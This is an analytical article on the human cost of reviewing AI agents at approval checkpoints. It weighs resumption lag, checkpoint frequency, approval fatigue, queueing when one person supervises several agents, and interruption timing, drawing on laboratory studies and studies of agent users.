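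But after each return, people were also slightly slower for a few clicks beyond the first. When the screen merely went blank for up to 5 seconds, the next three clicks averaged 0.66 to 0.69 seconds each, compared with 0.62 seconds without interruptions. Someone who has to stop every few clicks would rarely work at full speed.

For decisions, the evidence suggests that frequent interruptions do more harm. Monk cites a 1999 experiment by Speier, Valacich and Vessey in which people made slower and less accurate decisions with 12 interruptions per trial than with 4. Judging a database change is more like making those decisions than like pressing the next button on a recorder.

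*Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers, 2019) found no reliable effect of interruption frequency on resumption lag. In the study, 54 students planned parts of a trip to Chicago, such as choosing a rental car, while pop-up messages interrupted each task either once or three times. When the pop-ups came at natural breaks, the average lag was 3.0 seconds with one interruption and 3.3 with three. When they came in the middle of a step, it was 9.6 seconds with one and 7.6 with three, but the students varied too much for that difference to be reliable. One and three interruptions are close together, so the study may have missed an effect that would appear with 20.

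### A 60-minute run

A worked example shows how the cost of each checkpoint can fall while the total rises. Suppose an agent works for 60 minutes and stops N times at even intervals, the last time when it finishes. The reviewer does other work in between. Leaving catch-up aside for now, suppose her lag at each stop is 10 seconds plus the square root of the gap in seconds. The 10 seconds stand for finding the right window and reorienting, which she has to do however short the gap, and the square root is the form of decay in the memory-for-goals model. Each gap lasts 3,600/N seconds, so:

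total lag = N · (10 + √(3600/N)) = 10N + 60√N

Next, suppose that catching up takes six seconds of reading per minute of agent work. If the reviewer reads about each step only once, catch-up takes 360 seconds in total, however many checkpoints there are. If she rereads the whole history at every checkpoint, it takes 360(N + 1)/2 seconds. All these parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for agent review.

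| Checkpoints | Gap | Lag at each, before catch-up | Total lag, before catch-up | Total if she reads each step once | Total if she rereads everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 min | 70 s | 70 s | 430 s | 430 s |
| 4 | 15 min | 40 s | 160 s | 520 s | 1,060 s |
| 16 | 3 min 45 s | 25 s | 400 s | 760 s | 3,460 s |
| 60 | 1 min | about 18 s | about 1,065 s | about 1,425 s | about 12,045 s |

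The total lag would rise with more checkpoints even without the fixed 10 seconds. Going from 4 checkpoints to 16 cuts the gap to a quarter but only halves its square root, so the part of the total that depends on the gap doubles. More checkpoints would reduce the total only if the lag grew more than in proportion to the gap, and the laboratory curves are much flatter than that. On the video recorder, people who had been away 19 times as long took only about 45% longer to resume. The fixed 10 seconds per checkpoint increases the total further, and above 36 checkpoints it accounts for more than half of the total lag.

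Rereading takes far more time than either part of the lag. With 60 checkpoints, a reviewer who starts from the beginning each time spends about three hours reviewing roughly one hour of work. Few people would do that, but some developers feel they have to review everything again after each correction, so a real reviewer's time might fall between the last two columns.

The table also leaves out time that every request adds. If the reviewer takes half a minute to return to her own document, as in the web-shop example, 4 checkpoints add 2 minutes and 60 add half an hour. The agent also has to wait. With a notice delay of six minutes, it would be idle for 24 minutes over 4 checkpoints and for more than an hour and a half over 16, not counting the reviews themselves. A reviewer who gets a request every minute would probably give up on other work and watch the agent. She would then have almost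 no lag, but she would lose the hour she hoped to gain by delegating.

### When early checks save time

The example ignores the main reason for checkpoints, that the agent may make mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) weighed the time people spend on checks against the time they lose to errors. They first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. After a run, people usually looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check, but one also said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

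Their mathematical model assigns a time to each of these activities and a probability that the agent gets each step right. It assumes that an early mistake makes all later work unusable. An algorithm then works backward from the last step to find the schedule of checks with the shortest expected time.

One of their simulated tasks, which has 16 steps, shows the trade-off. Checking the result takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing a step takes 10 seconds. Suppose the person adds a check after step 8. If the agent has already made a mistake, the check catches it before the agent builds eight more steps on it, which saves 80 seconds of redoing. If the first mistake comes later, the person can start looking for it at step 9 instead of step 1, which saves 24 seconds. Counting only the first mistake, the extra check saves about 48 seconds on average when the agent gets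 91% of steps right. When the agent gets 99% right, it saves about 8 seconds, which is less than the 10 seconds the check takes.

The full algorithm gives the same result. In the simulations, it schedules a check after nearly every step when the agent gets 70% or fewer of its steps right, and only one check, at the end, when the agent gets 99% right.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules with 48 people and simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took 228.9 seconds on average with checks during the run, 13.54% less than the 264.7 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

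The average check took 38% less time when people also checked during the run, because they had to think about only the most recent steps. This is the most direct evidence from agent review that frequent checkpoints shorten each check. The total time spent on these checks still rose, as in the 60-minute example. The overall saving came from finding mistakes faster and having less work to redo. Since the agent's own work took up 78% of the time, most of the 36 seconds saved was probably waiting time rather than effort.

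However, the participants hadn't left the task. Between checks they saw a message that the agent was working, and the researchers gave them nothing else to do. The 38% therefore reflects having less to catch up on, not any change in how well people remembered the task after time away. Someone who had to stop working on a document for each extra check would also need time to get back into it, which could use up much of the 36 seconds. Participants with nothing else to do would also find the extra checks less disruptive.

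The 13.54% figure also depends on how often the agent fails. Every trial in the main comparison contained a mistake, though each participant also did one extra trial without one. In a run without mistakes, extra checks could only have added time. They cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

The schedules assumed that agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, which meant they would complete only about a third of the tasks without a mistake. Zhou and colleagues based these rates partly on their own trial runs and compared them with benchmark results from the time of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Agents now make fewer errors than that. Reviewers need fewer checks to save time when agents are more reliable, and under Zhou and colleagues' model, many short tasks need only one.

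That conclusion applies only to time. In the model, the agent can redo anything it gets wrong, but deleting the only copy of customers' delivery dates may be impossible to undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should also account for factors such as money and risk, and consider mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

### Whether the model accounts for the gap

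The model by Zhou and colleagues allows the time for a check to depend on the number of steps since the last one, so a check can take longer after a longer stretch of work. In their study, though, they used a single time for each type of task, which they estimated from a pilot with ten people and updated as the study went on.

An example in their appendix varies how long a check takes, but only by the step's position in the task. A check takes 5 seconds after the first step and half a second more for each later step, reaching 12.5 seconds after the sixteenth. The best schedule spaces the checks further apart near the end. In this example, checking step 12 takes the same time whether the person last looked at step 11 or hasn't looked at all.

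If checks really are 38% quicker when they cover less work, as their own result suggests, a fixed time per check overstates how long a second check takes soon after the first and understates how long a check takes after a long stretch of work. This would be easy to change, since the calculation already tracks both the last verified step and the next checkpoint. But the number of steps doesn't measure how long the reviewer was away. An agent can take ten steps in a minute while the reviewer watches, or take two steps and then wait overnight for her to come back. A model for a busy reviewer would need to include both the number of steps and the time away.

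### Fewer prompts and more time on each

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) seems at first to show that people spend longer on each prompt when there are fewer of them. Yan analyzed data from 113 people without a software background who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's request and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages.

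One group of 34 people decided on all 18 actions and took 142.1 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. A second group of 44 decided on only ten, because an AI model had already approved the other eight, and took 120.0 seconds, or about 12 seconds per action. Removing 44% of the prompts reduced the total time by only 16%.

People would probably have spent longer on the ten remaining prompts anyway, because the model had already approved the easy actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport or adding the trip to a calendar. The ten included all seven actions that went beyond the request, along with booking a $35 ride and deleting two items. The longer times therefore don't show that having fewer prompts made people slow down and think.

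That selection could account for the whole difference. If the first group also spent 12 seconds on each of the ten harder prompts, they had 22.1 seconds left for the eight easy ones, or about 2.8 seconds each, which is plausible for approving a calendar entry. To measure the effect of the number of prompts, researchers would have to compare how long each group took on the same ten actions, or remove prompts at random.

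A third group supports this explanation. These 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: allow, ask or never. They mostly chose "ask", and then received 10.9 prompts each on average. They spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, although they saw nearly as few prompts as the second group. The main difference may be the mix of prompts:

| Who decided which actions needed a prompt | Prompts per person | Share that went beyond the request | Time per prompt |
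|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every action needed one | 18 | 39% | 7.9 s |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 9.0 s |
| An AI model | 10 | 70% | 12.0 s |

Across the three groups, time per prompt rises with the share of questionable actions. Three groups are too few to establish a relationship, and the people who set rules also chose which prompts they would see. Still, the pattern fits the simple explanation that harder questions take longer.

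The extra easy prompts didn't obviously make people careless either. People who saw all 18 prompts approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, while those who saw ten approved 46% of the same actions, a difference that could be chance. People who had set their own rules approved 67% of the questionable actions they saw, despite seeing fewer prompts than the first group. Yan warns that this comparison isn't causal, because it covers only actions that people had chosen to decide on case by case.

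Setting the rules also used up much of the time they saved. The third group spent 128.8 seconds in total, including roughly half a minute on the rules, which was not reliably less than the 142.1 seconds for people who answered every prompt. The rules might save time overall if used for longer, since people set them only once. The whole session took about 11 minutes, so it is weak evidence about people who have been answering prompts for months.

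### How approval becomes a habit

Repeated prompts can also take less time because of habituation, in which people pay less attention to similar prompts as they recur and stop reading them. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the real share may well be higher.

In interviews, one developer described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Another sometimes turned the prompts off because clicking every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third said there were too many requests to go through at all. All three were reacting to the number of prompts, and each had found a way to avoid most of the effort of reviewing them.

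Becoming less careful with experience can be reasonable. In the same survey, 57% were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, based on experience or reputation. Someone who has seen an agent run the same test command 50 times has good reason to spend less time on the next request. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study compared this to supervising a new employee and checking their intermediate work until they had done the job correctly several times.

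People also relax less about some requests than others. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The danger is greatest when a harmful request looks routine. If the web-shop agent has asked to run ten harmless database commands in the past hour, the developer may approve the eleventh before noticing that it deletes a column.

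Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and link this to approval fatigue. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts may deserve approval. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of those that went beyond what was asked. If nearly all prompts in a real project are reasonable, even a careful reviewer will approve about nine in ten.

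Falling response times are also hard to interpret. In Powers's experiment, students who saw two pop-ups spent 10.4 seconds on the first and 8.0 on the second. Students who saw six also spent less time on the later ones. The pop-ups never required any action, so the students were right to skim them. With approval prompts, a similar drop could mean that reviewers had learned where to find the important details, or that they had stopped looking for them.

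Researchers could distinguish habituation from efficiency by occasionally including a request that reviewers should refuse and checking whether they miss more of these as prompts accumulate. None of these studies did that over weeks of real work. Without such a test, habituation can look like efficiency. Suppose the reviewer in the 60-minute example starts approving each of her 60 requests after a three-second glance. She would spend 180 seconds in total, less than half of the 400 seconds she loses to lag alone with 16 checkpoints. Judged by response times, the 60 checkpoints would look more efficient, although she would no longer be recovering the context at any of them.

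## Reviewers who handle several agents or other work

Other work makes each checkpoint take longer and limits how many agents one person can keep running. If an agent runs for ten minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, a formula from robot research gives a limit of about four agents. Requests that arrive at the same time lower that limit further. How much switching between agents slows a reviewer is less certain. An influential robot experiment inferred the effect instead of timing it, and a 2026 experiment with several coding agents asked participants to rate it.

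### What a second agent adds

Suppose the web-shop developer also has an agent building a refunds page. At 10:31 both agents need an answer, and she spends five minutes on the refunds agent first, so her gap for the delivery agent grows from 31 minutes to 36. The extra five minutes alone should hardly slow her return. By the memory-for-goals formula, recalling one goal takes about a third of a second longer, and the delivery agent has stopped, so she has nothing more to catch up on. A longer gap delays her more when the agent keeps working, because she then has more to catch up on.

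The two tasks are also easy to confuse because both involve date columns in the orders database, and a cue works best when few goals share it. She might remember that the warehouse reads one of the columns but not which. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues kept to one branch (a separate line of changes to the code) at a time because several became confusing too quickly. In *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), seven coding agents also did worse, resolving 11.5 percentage points fewer tasks on average when they had to switch among unfinished ones.

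Meanwhile, the delivery agent's request waits in a queue. The five minutes cost the developer no effort, but they delay the feature.

Finally, she has to return to her planning document. She goes through the half-minute resumption lag twice if she returns after each request, but only once if she answers both in one visit. However, she may remember less of the document after two database decisions than after one, since demanding interruptions lengthened the lag in the laboratory.

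### How many agents one person can run

Robot researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can keep working at once. The formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*:

fan-out = (time unattended / time needed from the person) + 1

Time unattended is how long a robot stays acceptably effective while the person ignores it. For an agent with approval checkpoints, it's roughly the time until its next request.

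Suppose each agent runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of the reviewer's judgement. The fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. While the reviewer deals with one agent, the other five run, and she gets back to the first just as it stops again. If she also has a resumption lag of 1 minute, each request takes 3 minutes and the fan-out falls to 10/3 + 1, or about 4.3, so in practice she can handle four agents.

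The "plus one" is the agent the reviewer is dealing with, which isn't working if it has stopped for approval. A later version of the formula, in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, divides the time a robot is active by the time the person spends on it. By that formula, the reviewer keeps 5 agents working without the lag and about 3.3 with it.

Letting agents run longer helps less than the formula suggests, because a longer run leaves more to catch up on. Suppose the extra minute is spent entirely on catching up, at six seconds of reading per minute of agent work. The fan-out is then 4.3 for ten-minute runs and 8.5 for one-hour runs, and it stays below 11 however long the agents run. Olsen and Goodrich similarly point out that the time a robot runs unattended and the effort it demands aren't independent.

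The formula also assumes that the reviewer does nothing else. With the 1-minute lag, each agent takes 3 of every 13 minutes, or 23% of her time. Two agents would take 6 of every 13 minutes, and returning to her document twice would take 1 more minute in total. She would have 6 minutes left for writing, split into two periods of about 3 minutes each.

The same fractions can be added up for a mixture of agents. An agent that needs half of the reviewer's time can run alongside one that needs a third, but adding another that needs a quarter would overload her. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses measurements of how long robots can be neglected before their performance drops too far to identify which teams of robots one person could manage.

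### Switching costs in robot experiments

Olsen and Goodrich divide the time a person spends on a robot into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They think understanding the situation, which they call context acquisition, probably limits fan-out most. Context acquisition corresponds to recall and catch-up at a checkpoint. They also warn that software that picks the next robot could lengthen this part, because the person may not know why that robot was picked.

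Olsen and Wood tested the formula in 2004 with groups of eight people who raced to find targets in simulated mazes. Each person had up to 18 robots, far more than they could use. Since nobody can observe when a person is thinking about a particular robot, the researchers calculated "interaction effort" by dividing the time a robot stayed active by the average number of active robots. The result is a relative score, not a time in seconds.

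In one set of races, Olsen and Wood varied the speed of robots that could bounce off obstacles. Slower robots ran longer before they needed help, so people could use more of them. As the number of active robots rose from 1.6 to 4.4, the effort score rose from about 2.5 to 3.5. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase to monitoring and switching between more robots. However, the increase may be about 20% instead of 40%, because dividing the reported averages for the slowest robots gives a score of 3.05 instead of 3.51.

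The other races show no such increase. In the easier mazes, people kept an average of 9.1 robots active when the robots could plan short routes, compared with 1.8 when the robots could only go straight. The effort scores were 2.7 and 2.9, which is not a reliable difference. The better robots may have saved people enough planning to hide the extra effort of switching. A maze map also shows every robot's position at a glance, and no equivalent view exists for half an hour of code changes.

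Switching can greatly impair performance in robot supervision, and the effect differs between tasks, so even a precise figure would not apply directly to code review.

### More agents, longer gaps

Adding an agent can increase the time a reviewer needs to handle each request from the other agents. Once requests start to wait, each new agent lengthens the time before she returns to any given one. If her resumption lag grows with her time away, each request then takes her longer, which delays her return further.

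The table continues the example with 2 minutes of judgement and a 1-minute lag after a 10-minute gap. Agents make requests at regular intervals, and the reviewer answers them in turn. The figures are requests answered per hour.

| Agents | Lag stays at 1 min | Lag grows with the square root of the gap | Lag grows in proportion to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 18.0 |
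| 6 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 3.0 |

Adding agents beyond the fifth doesn't increase the number of requests the reviewer answers when the lag is constant, and reduces it when the lag grows. In the last column, six agents lengthen the gap to 20 minutes and the lag to 2 minutes, so she answers fewer requests than with four. With ten agents, she returns to each one after three hours and needs 18 minutes to recover its context.

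The last column is surely too pessimistic for agents that stop and wait, because memory decay slows over time and a stopped agent produces no new work to catch up on. The column is more plausible for agents that continue with other parts of their task, though the delay also matters less then. The middle column has the shape of the memory-for-goals curve, but it starts at 1 minute, much longer than the few seconds the curve gives for a single goal. If decay were the only problem, the feedback would be weak. Interference between ten similar tasks could make it stronger, but no experiment has measured this effect with agents.

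### When requests arrive together

The formula uses averages. In the example, four agents need the reviewer for only 12 of every 13 minutes on average, but their requests arrive unevenly. Sometimes three agents stop within a minute of each other and the last waits six minutes, and at other times none needs her. She can't use the quiet period to answer later requests in advance, so that capacity is lost. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) draws the same distinction between robots' average demand on a person's attention and simultaneous demands that cause bottlenecks.

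A standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer shows the size of the effect. In this example, each agent runs for an average of 10 minutes and then needs an average of 3 minutes of review, and the resumption lag is constant. In the random case, the run and review times follow exponential distributions, so they vary widely.

| Agents | Average wait, regular | Average wait, random | Agents at work, regular | Agents at work, random |
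|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.7 min | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | none | 1.6 min | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | none | 2.8 min | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 min | 4.4 min | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 5.0 min | 6.4 min | 3.3 | 3.1 |

With four agents and random timing, requests wait almost 3 minutes on average, even though the reviewer is idle 24% of the time. Going from four agents to six adds only about 0.6 agents' worth of work and more than doubles the wait. A reviewer who wants to keep the average wait below 2 minutes would therefore need to run three agents instead of four. Starting them all at once could lengthen the waits, because their first requests may come close together.

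Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, distinguish the time a robot waits in a queue, the time it waits because the person has lost track of it, and the time the person takes to decide which robot to deal with. The notice delay at a checkpoint can include all three. A better alert can shorten the wait when the reviewer hasn't noticed a request, but not when she is busy with another agent.

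### Which request to answer first

Software could shorten the queue by choosing the order in which the reviewer handles requests. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) tested this with simulated rescue robots that sometimes got stuck. In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots. They saw either every alarm at once, only the oldest unresolved alarm, or no alarms.

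People who saw only the oldest alarm took longer to mark victims than people who could choose among all the alarms, even though the failures were equally hard to fix and the order shouldn't have mattered. But they didn't find fewer victims or search a smaller area.

A second experiment used eight robots and failures that took different amounts of time to fix. Showing the quickest repair first worked about as well as letting people choose which failure to fix, and both led people to fix more failures than showing the oldest first. People found choosing more frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the quickest-first order also grouped similar failures, so people could keep using the same procedure.

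That complicates the advice to keep similar tasks apart. If the web-shop developer answers two database requests in a row, she needs to think through the rules for safe changes only once, but she is also more likely to mix up the columns. Grouping probably works best when the requests need the same method and few facts specific to each task.

Lewis and colleagues also checked whether people who chose for themselves moved between robots that were closer together, which might have made each situation easier to grasp. They didn't; the average distances in the first experiment were 23.1 with free choice and 22.7 with the oldest alarm first. The reason for free choice's advantage remains unclear, but the advantage is a good argument for showing reviewers the whole list of pending requests.

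### A model of agents sharing one person

The model by Wang and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers both which question the person should answer and whether an agent should ask at all. Their example is two coding agents that stop at the same time. One needs the time zone that defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs the rule on whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

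The model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can either search existing records for its answer or do other work, and the person answers at most one question.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the answer may not be in the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time if it's there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the chance falls to about 21%, and after two, to about 14%. At some point, asking is a better choice than searching again.

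Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while the agent keeps working. They also show that no method that ranks each question separately is always optimal, because which question should go first depends on all the others waiting.

One method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for deciding when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a case study in which agents handled purchases.

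These results assume fixed penalties for each question and answer, regardless of how long the reviewer has been away. If the answering penalty instead grew with time away, at the same steady rate for every task, the order of answers wouldn't change the total, because each minute of waiting would add the same amount to any question. If it grew quickly at first and then flattened, as memory decay does, answering the most recently left task first would minimize the total.

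If only decay mattered, starting with the most recently left task would save little time. Suppose a reviewer left one task a minute ago and another an hour ago, and each has a request that takes three minutes to answer. If the lag is 10 seconds plus the square root of the gap in seconds, as in the 60-minute example, starting with the recent task saves about six seconds in total, which wouldn't justify leaving an urgent request in the queue.

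The fixed capacity is a bigger omission. The person can answer one question in every period when she is available, even after hours away. If she needed two periods to recover, all the other agents would wait an extra period. The model leaves out this delay, and with it the feedback from longer gaps to longer queues. It could also have agents ask too early or too late. A rising fee makes a successful search more valuable, because the agent avoids the fee, but makes a failed search worse, because the agent then asks later, when the fee is higher.

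### Developers who run several coding agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at their own organization in June 2026. The participants spent 45% of their coding time running several agents in parallel, 49% with a single agent and 6% without AI. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. That is close to the practical number in the queueing example, but the interviews don't show that waiting requests kept them from running more.

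Most of the 14 participants began running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting for one to finish. One said this meant "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. All said that coordinating and monitoring the agents added work. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the two events that needed an immediate answer. Sometimes they found that an agent had been stuck waiting for them.

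The interviewees had developed five kinds of remedy. They planned which tasks could run together, separated tasks that might conflict, kept written records, arranged their screens to show every agent, and looked for signs that an agent needed help. Seven kept text files of decisions and results, which they could read when they returned to a task.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which combines a planning tool, automatic session logs and a dashboard of what each agent is doing. In August 2026, 16 developers used it for one set of six coding tasks and their choice of ordinary Copilot tools for another, with 20 minutes for each set. Half used ParallelPilot first, and the researchers also varied which project went with which tools.

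| Average result | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Switching sessions disrupted my focus" (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Tasks completed per minute rose by 63%. Participants reported slightly more control and thought their interventions redirected the agents better, but both increases could easily be due to chance. Nine participants saw no difference between the setups in how easy the output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier with the ordinary tools.

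These results are encouraging for notice delay, since participants felt much better able to tell when an agent needed them. They are weaker evidence about resumption lag, because the switching costs were self-reported and nobody timed how long participants took to recover a task's context. Long and colleagues acknowledge that 20-minute blocks may overstate how well people would remember where each session stands in real work.

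Participants also didn't have to review or merge the code. The researchers checked that the reported changes existed but did not measure how well anyone verified them. Requiring review could have changed the results a great deal. People who judged an agent's finished web research took nearly four minutes per answer. At that rate, reviewing six tasks would take about 23 minutes, longer than the whole block.

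The 63% may also come more from planning than from easier switching. ParallelPilot used an AI model to identify which tasks depended on each other or changed the same files, and participants rated that planning view 6.63 out of 7 for usefulness. They gave the dashboard 6.88 and the session logs, which were meant for recovering context, 5.09. The experiment tested all the parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

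Some participants thought ParallelPilot made them less familiar with the work. Two said that when they switched between sessions without it, working out what each agent was doing refreshed their memory. One described using it as "giving up my internal representation", and another was less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. A reviewer who relies on status summaries may notice requests sooner but take longer to judge them.

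### Whether developers notice that they switch more

People may not realize how often they change tasks. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs from 400 developers who regularly used an AI assistant in their code editor with logs from 400 who never used one. The logs run from October 2022 to October 2024 and contain 151.9 million events, covering typing, deleting, debugging, pasting and window activations (returns to the editor from another program).

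AI users' monthly activations rose by an average of 6.4 each month, while non-users' fell by 7.6. Over two years, that amounts to roughly 150 more returns a month for AI users and 175 fewer for non-users.

In a separate survey of 62 developers who had used AI for coding, 53% said it hadn't changed how often they switched context. About 26% thought they switched more, and 21% thought they switched less. These results fit the idea that people overlook extra switching but can't establish it, because the researchers did not compare each person's answer with their logs. The question also asked about switching between tasks or trains of thought, which someone can do without leaving the editor.

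The logs don't show that AI caused the extra switching either. The developers chose whether to use the assistant, and some non-users may have used ChatGPT in a browser. AI users' typing also grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users, so they may have switched more because they were doing more work in the editor.

The data also predate the widespread use of coding agents that work unattended for half an hour. A developer in 2023 might have left the editor for ten seconds to look something up, and her return looks the same in the logs as one after an hour on another task. A similar study of agent users could record which task each window belongs to and how long the person had been away from that task.

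## Warnings, timing and cues that shorten the lag

In laboratory tasks, people resume an interrupted task a few seconds faster if they can prepare before leaving, if the interruption comes at a natural break, or if the screen still shows what they were using. Nobody has measured whether any of this helps a reviewer return faster to an agent's request. In the closest test with real agents, from October 2026, researchers gave people a reason to stay with the agent while it worked, so they left and returned less often.

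### Preparing before leaving

In the tank-planning experiment by Trafton and colleagues, eight of the 17 participants received an eight-second warning before each interruption. A window with a pair of eyes flashed in the corner of the screen, and the mouse and keyboard stopped working, so they could think about their plan but not continue it. The other nine went straight to the aircraft display. All participants talked aloud, which let the researchers count how often they prepared to resume the task.

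The warned participants prepared for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, although nobody had suggested it. The unwarned participants prepared for only 3.1, and had to do it while classifying aircraft. Most of the preparation (62%) concerned what to do next rather than where things stood, and 79% of it referred to something visible on the screen. For example, one participant planned to adjust a tank's munitions after returning to the task.

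In the first 20-minute session, the warned group resumed faster than the unwarned group. By the second session there was no reliable difference, because the unwarned group had improved with practice and the warned group hadn't. The warning took eight seconds and saved about four at most. Trafton and colleagues predict from their model that a warning of one or two seconds would work equally well, but they didn't test this.

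Hodgetts and Jones froze the disk puzzle for two seconds before the mood checklist covered the screen. After the checklist, students took 4.8 seconds to make their next move, compared with 6.7 when it had appeared at once, so they saved about as much time as they had spent waiting. When the checklist opened in the corner and left the puzzle visible, the next move took 4.9 seconds without any pause.

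Longer warnings don't clearly shorten the lag. Altmann and Trafton tested warnings of two, four, six and eight seconds with 96 students, half of whom saw a blank screen instead of the tank display during the warning. Seeing the display made a reliable difference only at eight seconds. Even then, the students who saw it don't seem to have resumed faster than after shorter warnings. Instead, those with the blank screen seem to have slowed down, perhaps because their minds wandered.

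A warning probably helps most with information that is hard to look up again. Morgan, Patrick and Tiley (2013), in *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy*, gave people a copying task in which seeing the original again took more or less effort. The group that had to make the most effort benefited most from a five-second warning, resuming more of the interrupted trials and carrying out more steps correctly from memory. By contrast, Cane, Cauchard and Weger (2012), in *The time-course of recovery from interruption during reading*, found that extra time before an interruption didn't help people get back into a text, perhaps because they could reread it.

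The web-shop developer leaves a task twice. When she leaves the agent at 10:00, she chooses the moment herself, so she can prepare for as long as she wants. Eight seconds of rehearsal would probably help little over a gap of 31 minutes. Writing down the fact about the warehouse would help much more, because she can't look it up later. If she includes that fact in her request, the agent may never propose the deletion. When she leaves her document at 10:30:50, the notification is her warning, provided it doesn't cover the screen before she finishes her sentence. No experiment has tested either kind of preparation at an approval checkpoint.

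### Interrupting at a natural break

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) interrupted twelve people who were planning routes, editing a document or sorting email. In earlier work, they had used pupil size to estimate how hard people were thinking at each point in such tasks. In the editing task, the easiest point was between the last edit and saving, and the hardest was between placing the cursor and typing the change. An experimenter watched each participant's screen from another computer and, at the chosen moment, sent a news article for the participant to title.

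People took 2.1 seconds to resume after interruptions at the easiest points and 6.7 seconds after interruptions at the hardest. Interruptions at random moments led to a lag of 5.7 seconds, so software that interrupts whenever an update is ready may cause delays close to the worst case. A better moment was usually only a few seconds away.

Some of this advantage may come from the next step rather than the timing. After the last edit, people only had to save the document, whereas someone about to type a change had to remember or reread what it was. Iqbal and Bailey didn't subtract the time the next step normally takes.

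The experiment in *Opportune moments for task interruptions* did make that comparison, and the differences were much smaller. Students made six judgments about digits in a fixed order, which they seemed to treat as two groups of three. An interruption between the groups added 0.52 seconds, which was less than one just before the third judgment added (0.64 seconds) but not less than one before the second (0.49 seconds). The article also describes an earlier experiment in which well-timed interruptions were less annoying but didn't make people resume faster.

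Good timing may matter more in larger tasks. In Powers's trip-planning experiment, the lag was at least twice as long when interruptions came in the middle of a step as when they came at natural breaks. *Oasis* (2010), which describes a system for linking notifications to breaks in a person's work, cites other studies in which holding notifications until a break shortened the lag. It distinguishes fine, medium and coarse breaks, which in the developer's document might be the ends of a sentence, a paragraph and a section.

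An agent's work also has natural breaks, but they may not coincide with the reviewer's. At 10:25 the agent has finished most of the code, so this is a sensible place for it to stop because the developer can catch up on a nearly complete piece of work. But she may be halfway through a difficult sentence, and the agent has no information about the document she is writing. Only software that could follow her work could hold the notification until she finished the sentence.

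Holding a request also keeps the agent waiting. By Iqbal and Bailey's figures, a well-timed interruption saves the reviewer about four seconds, so it is easily worth waiting five seconds for her to finish a sentence. Waiting two minutes for her to finish a section delays the agent by 30 seconds for every second she saves, which makes sense only if the agent has other work to do or her time is far more valuable. Iqbal and Bailey's figures come from ordinary computer tasks, and nobody seems to have tested the timing of approval requests in this way.

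### Waits too short for other work

When the agent needs only a minute or two, the reviewer has to decide whether to leave at all. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily agent users at a large technology company. Eleven said they switched to other work while they waited, ten said they often watched the agent, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

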